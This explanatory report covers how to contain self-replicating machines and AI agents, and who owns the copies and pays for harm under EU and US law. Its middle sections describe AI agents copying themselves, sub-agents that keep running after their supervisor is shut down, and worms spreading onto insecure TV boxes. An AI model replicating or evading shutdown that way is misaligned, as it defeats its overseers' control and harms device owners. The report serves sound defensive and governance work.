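The guidelines follow a model from biology, a field with much more experience of governing things that multiply. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it inside bacteria. Some worried that, for example, a gene from a cancer-causing virus might spread through bacteria in the human gut. A committee of leading scientists proposed a voluntary pause in certain experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume them.

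They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the likely danger and to combine two kinds of containment. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory through equipment, procedures and training. Biological containment uses weakened organisms that can survive only under laboratory conditions, and carriers for the new DNA that can multiply only in certain hosts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from good practice at an open bench to a sealed laboratory with airlocks.

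The NIH also required that, for a host in the more secure class, fewer than one cell in 100 million let the new DNA escape under specified test conditions, either by surviving or by passing the DNA to another organism. One strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* met this standard partly because it needed a chemical rarely found outside the laboratory, much as a machine might need a part that its makers withhold. A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain about a trillion cells, so even a strain that just met the standard could leave up to 10,000 survivors after a spill. Laboratories therefore still needed the sealed room as well as the weakened organism.

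Lewis reports no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA in the 34 years after Asilomar. As experience accumulated, the NIH relaxed its rules, and many experiments moved to ordinary laboratories. Privately funded researchers also voluntarily submitted their plans for review. This history shows that scientists can start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence comes in, but it doesn't prove that the containment worked, because the experiments may have been harmless anyway.

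Lewis attributes the meeting's success to its narrow scope. The participants discussed safety and left out biological weapons, patents and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics later objected that scientists had regulated themselves without involving the public in decisions that affected it.

Much of this carries over to machines, including using independent layers and matching them to the danger. Funding agencies could also make containment a condition of their grants. The numerical standard is harder to transfer. Biologists can grow billions of bacteria overnight and count the survivors, but an engineer would need about 300 million trials without an escape to show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine escapes less than once in 100 million trials. A company that tested 64 robot cells and saw no failures could claim only that the failure rate was probably below about 5 per cent.

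Engineers would have to rely more on analysing the design, but they have some advantages over biologists. They can omit an ability from a machine, whereas a weakened bacterium may regain a lost ability through mutation or by acquiring genes from its neighbours. Large machines are also much easier to find and count than bacteria.

### Containing the robot cell

These measures perform differently when applied to the robot cell. The table assumes that all cells finish a copy at the same time, every 60 days, and that each measure works as intended.

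| Measure | Cells on day 360 | Main cost | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | None | Not applicable |
| Controllers for only ten new cells | 11 | A locked store and a manager's time | Another source of controllers |
| Instructions from a central server | 64, or fewer if the company stops sending them | All building stops if the server fails | A cell that records its instructions |
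| Encrypted or error-corrected plans | 64 | Some extra memory | A fault in the hardware |
| A counter that starts at three | 8 | Resetting the counter for further growth | One counter that sticks |
| One supervised hall that builds a cell every 60 days | 7 | The cells no longer multiply | A second place to build |

Withholding controllers is the most cost-effective measure. The company already has to buy them, so it only has to change who can release them. It can set the limit at any number and raise it later, without giving up fast growth in the meantime. Motors would be a worse choice because so many suppliers sell them. The company could also order controllers that stay locked until an engineer enters a code for that serial number. The list of codes would then show the maximum number of cells that could exist, restoring the count that an ordinary risk assessment depends on.

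Withholding the controllers fails if someone takes the plans and adapts them to a different controller. A sensible second measure is to keep the building instructions on the company's server and send them only for approved copies. If each safeguard failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But an intruder who stole one manager's password might be able to release the controllers and send the instructions, so different people should control the two safeguards.

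The other measures add less. The cell can't leave the building on its own, so a sealed room would help little. Encryption would catch copying errors, but these are rare in a population this small. It would miss crooked frames, which a check of each new cell against a master gauge would catch. Cells that are already running need no special switch, because the company can cut off their electricity.

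## Containing AI systems that copy themselves

The robot cell's owner can limit copying by locking up the controllers. Nobody has a similar hold over the copying agent, because its weights are public and suitable computers are common. An AI agent still needs a model, permission or some other means to start a new program, and a computer to run it on. Four groups control access to these things:

- the developer, which can keep the model's weights private
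- the organisation that uses the agent, which can require permission for new copies
- the computing provider, which rents out servers
- the makers and owners of devices, who can close the flaws that let intruders in.

### Protecting the weights

If a model's weights never leave the developer's computers, the model cannot run anywhere else. Larger weights are easier to protect because they take longer to transfer. Nolan mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some leading models. At 5 trillion parameters and two bytes each, a model takes up 10 terabytes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to 1 megabyte per second, transferring a full copy would take about 116 days. The same limit would still allow the servers to send customers more than 150,000 words of answers every second.

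Anyone who obtained the weights would also need a data centre to run them. Watkins, an expert interviewed by Live Science, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so much computing power.

The forum essay *Personality self-replicators* describes an agent that rents its model and copies only its text files. Protecting the model's weights does not stop such an agent from copying itself, but the model's developer can close the accounts that the copies use if it can tell the copies from ordinary customers.

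The protection also ends permanently when a developer publishes the weights, because removing the file from its website does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### Permission for new copies

Some agents start others as a normal part of their work. Coding tools, for example, may divide a job among several worker agents. An organisation that uses such tools therefore needs rules about which new agents they may start, how long those agents may run and who pays for them.

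*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government's industry department, offers a framework for this with three tiers, based on who governs the interacting agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs them all. Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on common rules, as they might on a shared marketplace. In *open environments*, no central authority governs the agents.

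One failure in the singular tier is close to unwanted copying. A supervisor agent starts several sub-agents, someone shuts the supervisor down, and the sub-agents keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues attribute this to gaps in how the organisation tracks its agents and manages their lifecycle, from start to shutdown. They suggest three controls:

- Recursive shutdown: when a supervisor stops, it signals its sub-agents to stop too.
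- Time limits: each agent shuts down automatically after a set period.
- Caps: the platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once and how much they can use.

The time limits and caps are there to contain the damage if the shutdown signal fails.

How a limit passes to new copies matters as much as its size. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget copies itself, and the number of agents doubles every 5 days. If each copy gets a fresh $1,000, the 64 agents on day 30 can spend a total of $64,000. If each copy's money must come out of its parent's budget, the total can never exceed $1,000.

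The same is true of time limits. Suppose each agent makes one copy every 5 days and shuts down after 12. Each has time to make two copies, so the population keeps growing, and the shutdowns only lengthen its doubling time from 5 days to about 7. If every copy must instead stop on the same day as the original, all of them will be shut down after 12 days. This fits the framework's broader principle that an agent should pass on no more authority than it has, and usually less.

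A copy that starts without permission while its parent is still running raises a different problem, authorisation. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permission at every step that requires it, because a request from another agent doesn't prove a person approved it. They also want each running agent to have its own identity, linked to a named person accountable for it. Two copies running the same model would then have separate entries in the company's logs.

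Asking a person to approve every copy works only while there are few copies. If the number of copies doubles every 5 days, the reviewer would get about nine requests a day when there are 64 copies and nearly 570 when there are 4,096. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and pausing less important agents when requests exceed the cap. Automated rules could handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo.

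A sensible rule would require a person's approval for copying unless the company can still stop the new agent. A short-lived agent on the company's own server could start under a standing permission, but a copy on an outside computer would need approval.

All these controls depend on an organisation that wants to use them, and a criminal who downloads an open-weight model won't set a cap. Reid and colleagues mention replicating agent populations among the safety concerns related to their work, but they assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in any interaction. An agent that has escaped everyone's control is therefore at the edge of what their framework can handle. A company can tell its own agents to distrust such an agent and verify whatever it sends, but the company can't limit how many copies it makes or shut it down.

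### What computing providers can see

An agent that leaves its owner's servers needs another computer, and it may try to rent one. The models in UK AISI's RepliBench tests could do so unless they had to pass an identity check. These checks let a provider refuse a customer, and they link each server to someone accountable for it.

The need to pay for servers also limits how many copies can run. If a server costs $50 a day and the copy on it earns $40, the copy will eventually run out of money unless somebody supports it. If the provider quickly stops unpaid servers, only copies whose bills are paid can keep running there. If an agent uses somebody else's account, the provider may notice a sudden jump in use, or the account's owner may complain about the bill.

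Unauthorised copies are harder to recognise among paying customers, because many people legitimately rent a GPU server, download an open-weight model and leave it running. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are hosting unauthorised copies. A detection system that catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The provider could use the alarms to decide whom to investigate, but shutting down every flagged server would be wrong.

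Agents that copy only their text files would be even harder to detect. They can run on a small, cheap server without a GPU, and their traffic may look like any other customer's traffic to a rented model.

The provider also can't see what happens on computers that it doesn't rent out. A company's network staff may notice the copying on their own network, but few households have anyone watching for it. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

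### Open-weight models on household devices

An open-weight model that runs on household devices falls outside the first three groups because the developer has already released the weights, no organisation is managing the agent, and no provider is renting it a server. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public website. The main defence is then the security of the devices and their networks.

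Containment is a weak defence at present. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, cites a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf that infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. Another botnet, GreedyRat, rents out its victims' home internet connections. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that one account belonging to GreedyRat's operators showed over 450,000 active devices in September. According to the security researchers who investigated GreedyRat, at least one route of infection was a manufacturer's own software update, so owners can't always protect themselves by installing updates.

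Both botnets show how many poorly secured devices a self-replicating AI might find, though neither botnet is such an AI. The devices would not give it much computing power. Stanciuc reports the study's estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips. That would limit how much work the models could do, but some kinds of harm don't require much computing. GreedyRat, for example, may earn about $70,000 a month, largely from its victims' connections.

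Zhou and Freeman recommend making systems harder to infect but don't expect this to be enough. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

According to the study, internet providers could also help contain a spreading model. The model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and a provider could detect these transfers and quarantine the infected customers. Providers may have enough time to do this. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports the study's estimates that preparing devices to run a model would take 28 to 51 hours with a 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours with a 26-billion-parameter one. A provider that isolated an infected home within 24 hours would usually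 prevent the next copy. Faster devices or better models would leave less time.

Red Code, a security company, lists further measures, though they may not all be Anthropic's. They include watching for unauthorised software and for models that run for a long time on consumer devices, requiring a login by default, and setting up honeypots (decoy devices that attract intruders so that defenders can study them).

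Other groups scan the internet. In November 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 tools that let AI agents probe and break into computers with little human help. The scans find only publicly exposed installations, so their count is a minimum.

Defenders can stop an outbreak without securing every device. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2.43, fixing 59 per cent of the vulnerable devices would bring the number below one, assuming the agent picks its targets at random from that group. But if each copy could produce 14 others, as in the example where the agent went undetected for ten days, defenders would have to fix about 93 per cent. They would therefore have to fix fewer devices if they detected the agent faster.

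### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Fixing most of the vulnerable devices is difficult when their makers have little reason to help. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives makers a legal reason. It applies to "products with digital elements" on the EU market. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes these as a broad category of hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. An internet-connected TV box would qualify.

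The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties start at different times:

| Duty of the manufacturer | Applies from | Does it cover products already on the market before 11 December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Yes, even after support has ended |
| Design, develop and maintain products securely | 11 December 2027 | Only if someone substantially modifies them after that date |
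| Handle vulnerabilities during the support period | 11 December 2027 | Only if someone substantially modifies them after that date |

From December 2027, products will also carry the CE marking to show that they comply. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains that some products that are particularly important for security may need an independent assessment before they go on sale. National authorities will enforce the rules.

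The reporting duty is already in effect. Manufacturers must notify a national computer security incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a single platform, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The duty covers "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used. It also covers severe incidents, which according to TechTarget include the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. That would seem to cover an AI worm that installs itself on a TV box.

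itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. These suit a slow replicator quite well. If the number of copies doubles every 5 days, it grows by about 15 per cent in 24 hours and 52 per cent in 72. At the 53-minute doubling time implied by Palisade's simulator, it would double 27 times before the early warning was due. The national team may also delay passing the information to its counterparts in other countries, although the European Commission's *CRA reporting* limits this to exceptional circumstances with a cybersecurity justification.

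A manufacturer only has to report problems it knows about. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the Act does not require companies to search their old products for problems. A company that pays little attention to its old TV boxes may therefore have little to report.

The larger gap is that the Act sometimes requires a manufacturer to report a flaw but not to fix it. If the manufacturer of a TV box that went on sale in 2025 learns in December 2026 that a worm is exploiting the box, it must tell the authorities, but the Act doesn't require a repair. A new box that goes on sale in 2028 must meet the security requirements, and its manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities until the support period ends. After that, only the reporting duty remains, though people often keep devices for longer. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes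 responsibility for vulnerabilities as lasting for a product's "full operational lifecycle", but Addleshaw Goddard specifies that it ends with the support period.

The Act also can't protect devices outside the EU market. Brazil accounted for 19.4 per cent of the GreedyRat infections, and South Africa, Colombia and Venezuela also ranked high. A worm that spreads over the internet could use devices in those countries to attack European ones. The maker of an infected box may also be hard to identify, because different companies sell the same boxes under their own names.

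The Act should reduce the number of vulnerable devices in Europe as people replace their old ones. But if Zhou and Freeman's forecast is right, small models will pass their replication test about a year before the main security requirements apply. The first small models that replicate could then encounter devices that the Act has done little to secure.

### Containing the copying agent

Suppose a company runs the copying agent on 20 of its own servers to process documents. The agent can request a copy, but only the company's server management system can start one. That system allows at most 20 copies, deducts each copy's budget from its parent's, and stops the original agent and all its copies after 30 days. The agent's servers cannot connect to outside computers without a manager's approval.

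Starting from a single agent, the population would reach the cap around day 22 and stop growing. If the cap failed and the company had enough servers, there would be 64 copies by day 30, when the time limit would stop them all. The company should keep these controls outside the agent's files, since the agent may change those files as it works. It should also have different people manage the copying permissions and the network, as with the robot cell's controllers and instructions.

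Now suppose that someone releases the same agent on the internet. Its weights are already public, and it has no manager to enforce a budget or refuse a copy. Computing providers can deal with the copies on their own servers, but the rest are on other people's devices. The four assumptions behind ordinary risk assessments hold in the company but not on the internet:

| Assumption | On the company's servers | On other people's machines |
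|---|---|---|
| Someone knows how many copies there are | The management system counts them | Scans and reports give a partial count |
| Someone can answer for each copy | The company | Perhaps nobody whom investigators can identify |
| Copies stay where their owner put them | Yes, while the network restrictions work | No |
| Someone can switch them off | The company can stop them all at once | Owners and providers must stop them separately |

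Partial measures can together stop an agent from spreading. In the earlier example, the reproduction number was 2.43, with a new generation about every 6.4 days. If manufacturers and owners fixed half of the vulnerable devices, the reproduction number would fall to about 1.2. The agent would still spread, but its doubling time would rise to about 23 days. If internet providers also isolated a quarter of the infected homes before the agent could copy itself further, the reproduction number would fall to about 0.91 and the population would die out.

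Each new release would then infect about 11 machines on average before the agent disappeared. Since anyone can download the weights and release the agent again, the defences would have to stay in place.

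## Settling who owns the copies and who pays for harm

A company whose containment works may still end up with more machines than it bought, and somebody has to own the extra ones. If containment fails, somebody has to pay for the damage. Most rules on property and liability start from a sale or an order, but a machine can be copied without either. Some very old rules are useful here, such as those farmers used to settle who owned newborn lambs.

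### Who owns the machine itself

When livestock breed, the young normally belong to the mother's owner. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that this is because her owner loses the use of her during pregnancy and pays to feed her. He also described an exception for swans. A male swan stays with his mate, so his owner loses as much as hers does, and the two owners share the cygnets equally.

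The same reasoning applies to the robot cell. While a cell spends 60 days building a copy, it can't make anything for sale, and its owner bears that loss. That owner should therefore own the copy. If two cells with different owners built a copy together, the rule for swans would give each owner half of it.

Ownership of the copies is less clear when the original machine is hired. In *Tucker v Farm and General Investment Trust* (1966), the English Court of Appeal decided that lambs belonged to the farmer who was hiring the ewes, not to the finance company that owned them. If a court applied this rule to machines, a company that leased out one robot cell for a year might get one cell back while its customer kept the 63 copies made during the lease.

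The parent machine's owner may also not own the metal in the copy. Roman jurists disagreed about whether a thing made from someone else's materials belonged to the maker or to the owner of the materials. Under the emperor Justinian's sixth-century compromise, the owner of the materials got the thing if it could be turned back into them, as a bronze cup can be by melting. The maker got it if it could not, or if some of the materials were the maker's own. Under the modern German Civil Code, the maker owns the new thing unless the work is worth much less than the materials. A maker who gains ownership this way must compensate whoever lost the materials.

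Suppose a customer sends $20,000 of steel to the company that owns the robot cell, to be made into brackets. The cell instead uses the steel and $60,000 of the company's motors and controllers to build a copy of itself. If the finished copy is worth $200,000, the work added $120,000. Under both Justinian's rule and the German one, the company owns the copy and owes the customer for the steel.

American courts have been harsher on people who take materials deliberately. In 1850, New York's highest court decided that whiskey made from knowingly stolen corn belonged to the owner of the corn. A manager who knowingly used someone else's steel might likewise lose the whole cell. If the controller used the nearest steel and no person knew, it is unclear whether a court would call that deliberate. Delay also makes the dispute larger, because whoever owns the copy has a claim to the copies it makes.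 After 360 days of further copying, a dispute over one cell worth $200,000 would cover 64 cells worth $12.8 million.

A contract can avoid nearly all of this by stating who owns every copy, including copies of copies. These rules are much less useful for the copying agent. Writing a file to a stranger's disk doesn't change who owns the disk, so the important question is who has the right to copy the file.

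### Bowman v. Monsanto

Owning a machine doesn't include the right to copy it. In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to soybeans, a product that multiplies by itself.

Monsanto patented a genetic change that lets soybean plants survive the weedkiller glyphosate. One seed grows into a plant with dozens of genetically identical beans, each of which can grow into another such plant. Monsanto therefore sold the seeds under a licence that allowed farmers to plant them for only one season. Farmers could eat or sell the harvest but not replant it.

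Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, bought licensed seed every year for his main crop and kept to the terms. For a riskier late-season crop, he didn't want to pay Monsanto's price, so he bought ordinary beans from other farmers' harvests at a grain elevator, a business that stores grain and sells it for food and animal feed. He planted them and sprayed the field with glyphosate, which killed every plant without the patented trait. He saved seed from the survivors for the following year. He raised eight crops this way before Monsanto sued him, and the trial court ordered him to pay $84,456.

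Bowman relied on *patent exhaustion*, the rule that once a patent holder sells an article, or allows someone else to sell it, any later owner may use or resell that article without the patent holder's permission. The local farmers had sold their beans to the elevator lawfully, so Bowman argued that Monsanto could no longer control how those beans were used.

All nine justices ruled against Bowman because exhaustion applies only to the particular article sold, and he had made new ones. The Supreme Court cited its 1873 decision that the buyer of a patented machine gains no right to build another. If buyers could make endless copies, the inventor would be rewarded for only one sale instead of throughout the patent's 20 years. The justices pointed out that Bowman could still have eaten the beans, resold them or fed them to his animals.

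Bowman argued that seeds are special because planting is the normal way to use them, so a ban on replanting would take away the use he had paid for. The justices replied that the beans he had planted were meant for eating, and that a farmer who buys seed for planting gets a licence to grow a crop. Bowman also argued that beans sprout naturally, so the beans, not he, had made the copies. The justices called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and said Bowman was in control because he had chosen the beans, decided when to plant them, killed the ones he didn't want and saved the rest.

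The buyer of a patented robot cell would be in much the same position. The livestock rule could make the buyer the owner of all 63 copies made in a year, but the buyer could still owe the patent holder damages for making each one.

A seller who attaches no conditions is less well protected. In a footnote, the Supreme Court suggested that a farmer who bought Monsanto's seed without a licence agreement might reasonably claim an implied licence to grow one crop. Someone who bought a machine advertised as self-replicating could make a similar claim. A crop is naturally limited to one season, but a robot cell has no comparable limit, so the seller should state in the contract how many copies the buyer may make.

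### What the Court left open

The Supreme Court expressly limited its decision to Bowman's situation. It recognised that self-replicating inventions were becoming more common and more varied, and it left open cases where the product copies itself outside the buyer's control or where copying is a necessary but incidental step in using the product for something else.

Control is a matter of degree. A production manager who orders each new robot cell is at least as responsible as Bowman was. A manager who lets the controller decide but keeps the store stocked with motors probably is too, because the copying would stop without those deliveries. By contrast, the owner of a TV box on which a worm has installed itself has only plugged in the box. The degree of control matters because someone can infringe an American patent without knowing that it exists.

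Organic farmers had the same worry about seed or pollen blowing in from their neighbours' fields, so they asked the courts to declare that Monsanto couldn't sue them. A month after the *Bowman* decision, an appeals court dismissed their case because Monsanto had given binding assurances that it wouldn't sue growers whose crops contained only traces of its genes. The court relied on those assurances, so the legal question is still open.

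US copyright law already lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy if this is an essential step in using it, such as loading the program into a computer's memory to run it. The exception covers that temporary copy of an AI model, but wouldn't cover an agent that installs the model on a second computer so that two copies can run at once.

### Licences for software and weights

Anyone who wants more than this needs the copyright holder's permission, usually a licence. A commercial licence might allow ten installations and charge for an eleventh. If the buyer's agent makes 64, the buyer breaches the licence, regardless of how the copies came about.

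Licences for model weights have a weaker legal basis. It isn't settled whether copyright protects weights, because a training process produces the numbers and no person writes them. A developer may therefore have to rely on keeping the file secret and on contracts, which bind only people who have agreed to them. A US appeals court decided in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to have copyright, so if an agent rewrites its own program without human help, perhaps nobody holds the copyright in the changes.

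An open licence deliberately gives away most of these rights. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers of open-weight models use, lets anyone copy, change and pass on the material indefinitely. The developer can still require that its notices be preserved, but gives up the right to charge for each copy, limit the number of copies or withdraw the permission. The RepRap project used a stricter open licence, which requires people who distribute a changed design to share it on the same terms but does not limit the number of printers.

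Some licences for open-weight models forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, ends if the user breaks its terms. Such terms give the developer grounds to sue a company that misuses the model, but they are of little use against an anonymous person who has released a self-copying agent. If the agent's weights carry an Apache licence, copying them may not infringe anybody's copyright, and the offence lies in breaking into the computers the agent copies itself onto.

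### Copies built on the Moon

Most rules in space law depend on a launch. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, an object launched into space keeps the same owner when it lands on the Moon, and the country that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching country to register each object it sends into orbit or beyond.

When a machine builds a copy of itself from lunar soil, the copy has not been launched. The treaty mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but as a kind of launched object. That wording clearly covers a base assembled from delivered parts, but much less clearly a factory made of local metal. If NASA's lunar factory imported 5 tons of parts for each 100-ton copy, those 5 tons would be launched objects and the other 95 might not be.

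Ownership of the raw material is disputed too. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon. A 2015 US law lets citizens own the resources they extract there, but not everyone accepts that the treaty allows this. If the treaty does allow it, the ordinary rule about making things would give the copy to the factory's owner.

Liability for damage is harder to settle. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the country that launched an object pays for harm the object causes on the Moon if that country, or people it is responsible for, were at fault. A copy built there may have no launching country, so the victim would have to argue that the harm resulted from the launch of the original, perhaps many generations earlier.

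One part of the Outer Space Treaty works better because it covers activities instead of objects. Each country is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. A country could therefore require companies, as a condition of their licences, to report every copy and accept liability for it, without needing a new treaty.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

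On Earth, someone injured by a machine can often claim from its manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took all reasonable care. The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

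Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws through which the directive takes effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's version covers apps, other software and AI systems from that date. Other countries were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from before the deadline, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists Austria as having only a ministerial draft. In a country without a new law, people suing a private company generally must use the old one. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market.

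Several of the changes matter for machines that copy themselves:

- Software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.
- A digital file that controls machinery to make a physical object is also a product. The robot cell's building plans would qualify.
- A manufacturer that can still supply software updates keeps control of the product after the sale, and remains liable for defects that its software causes later.
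- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If a robot cell burned down the factory next door, the factory's owner would have to claim under another law.

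The European Union also exempted free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program is not liable, but a company that builds the program into a product it sells is liable for the program's defects. Software isn't exempt if the supplier charges for it. Nor is it exempt if the supplier takes users' personal data, unless the data is used only for purposes such as improving the software's security. It's less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services. A court might well call that commercial.

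### Who is liable for a fifth-generation copy?

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot cell to a company in Germany. The company's cells build one generation after another, and after 300 days a fifth-generation cell injures a visitor. The cause of the accident matters more than the number of generations, which makes no difference in itself because each cell is a separate product and the Directive treats anyone who makes a product for their own use as its manufacturer.

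| Cause of the accident | Who is probably liable |
|---|---|
| An error in the building plans supplied with the original | The original's manufacturer, for the plans, and the company, for the copy |
| A bent guide rail that first appeared in the third generation | The company; the original's manufacturer can argue that the defect arose later |
| A faulty motor | The motor's manufacturer and the company |
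| A faulty software update from the original's manufacturer | That manufacturer and the company |
| A change the company made to the plans | The company |

If two businesses are liable, the visitor can claim the full amount from either, and the businesses can divide the cost between themselves. The European Union's Directive also lets a court treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This might help people injured by the crooked cells in the earlier example, if a record shows which cells descend from the one with the bent rail.

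So a fairly ordinary law works well for the robot cell. The company can't avoid liability on the grounds that a machine built the copy. Each copy has its own ten-year period, so the company renews its liability whenever it makes another.

Suppose the copying agent's fifth generation installs itself on a family's TV box and wipes the only copy of their photographs from a connected drive. The Directive covers the destruction of private data, but the volunteers who published the model are exempt, and the person who released the agent may be impossible to find. Nobody is liable for that copy as a product, because nobody put it on the market or supplied it for first use in business.

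The family might do better to claim from the TV box's manufacturer. Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the European Union's rules don't reduce a manufacturer's liability merely because an attacker exploited the weakness. The Directive doesn't oblige manufacturers to provide security updates. But if a lack of updates within the manufacturer's control made the box unsafe, the manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the problem arose after the sale.

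This partly fills a gap in the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main security duties begin a year later. It also helps with unbranded boxes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer. If they can't identify any responsible business in the EU, they can ask the shop to name one or its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The family would still have to prove that the box was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the loss.

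### Strict liability, insurance or a duty on whoever started it

Product liability is a form of *strict liability*, which means that a person must pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Lawmakers could also impose strict liability on whoever operates a self-replicating machine. As a precedent, English law has long made people strictly liable for straying cattle. Similarly, in Germany, anyone who operates a genetic engineering facility or releases genetically modified organisms is strictly liable for harm caused by the organisms' altered properties, up to €85 million. The new Directive leaves such national laws on genetically engineered organisms in place.

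Strict liability gives operators a reason to control the number of copies, since each one adds to what they may owe. But it doesn't help a victim when the operator can't pay. In the earlier example, cleaning up after the copying agent cost about $2 million by day 60. With a million suitable computers available, the cost would pass $10 million around day 72 and reach about $470 million by day 120, which is more than most people who might release an agent could pay.

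Compulsory insurance would make more money available to compensate people who are harmed, as it does for cars. The premium would have to rise with the number of machines. At the injury rate assumed earlier for the robot cell and an average claim of $500,000, the expected cost is $500 per cell per year. An insurer that charged $500 to cover one cell and all its descendants would face about $8,000 in expected claims in the first year and $535,000 in the second, if growth continued. An insurer would therefore need to count the cells, and it might insist on a limit on their number before covering them. A fault inherited by all 64 cells could still produce dozens of claims at once.

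Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for AI agents could discourage businesses from using them at all unless the businesses can manage and insure the risk. That concern is reasonable for companies that keep good records of their agents, but it is a weaker argument for protecting companies that don't know how many they have.

A third option would make whoever started a chain of copies liable for harm done by all its descendants. This would be simple for victims, who wouldn't have to work out which copy made which, and it would put liability on the person best placed to prevent the first escape. But it could be unfair to someone whose machine another person stole or altered, and it would give later owners less reason to be careful. For an open-weight model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer or the person who launched the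 agent had started the chain. Few developers would publish their models if they were liable, but if liability fell on the person who launched the agent, there might be nobody to sue.

The best arrangement probably combines strict liability with a compensation fund. Whoever first sets a self-replicating machine running would be strictly liable and carry insurance until another identified person takes over responsibility for particular copies. A fund financed by the industry could compensate victims of copies that nobody can trace, much as motor insurers in many countries pay for accidents caused by unidentified drivers. The European Union's Directive already allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where nobody is liable, preferably without public money.

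Defendants will be tempted to blame the machine under any of these arrangements, as Bowman blamed his soybeans. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without enough safeguards and monitoring. Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of how adequate an AI company's safeguards must be.

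### A register of copies

These rules all depend on knowing who is responsible for a given copy. Blycha and colleagues propose a register to record this, as part of a system they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Every AI agent would have an entry linking it to a person or company. When an agent copied itself, the system would add the copy as a "child entry" under its parent before the copy did anything.

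Each copy would receive a digital credential derived from its parent's, and could never have more authority than its parent. The responsible person would set the rules for copying in advance, including the purpose, the number of copies and generations, and the computers the copies may use. Software would check each attempt to copy against these rules. Cancelling the parent's credential would also cancel those of its descendants.

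The proposal borrows from an old rule that human agents normally can't delegate their powers without permission. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, but Blycha and colleagues think the reason for the rule applies even more strongly to software that can appoint helpers faster than anyone can review them.

Limiting what each copy can spend doesn't limit what all the copies can spend together, so Blycha and colleagues add spending limits for the whole family of agents. They also limit how often the family can ask a person for approval, and they don't let an agent approve requests from its own copies.

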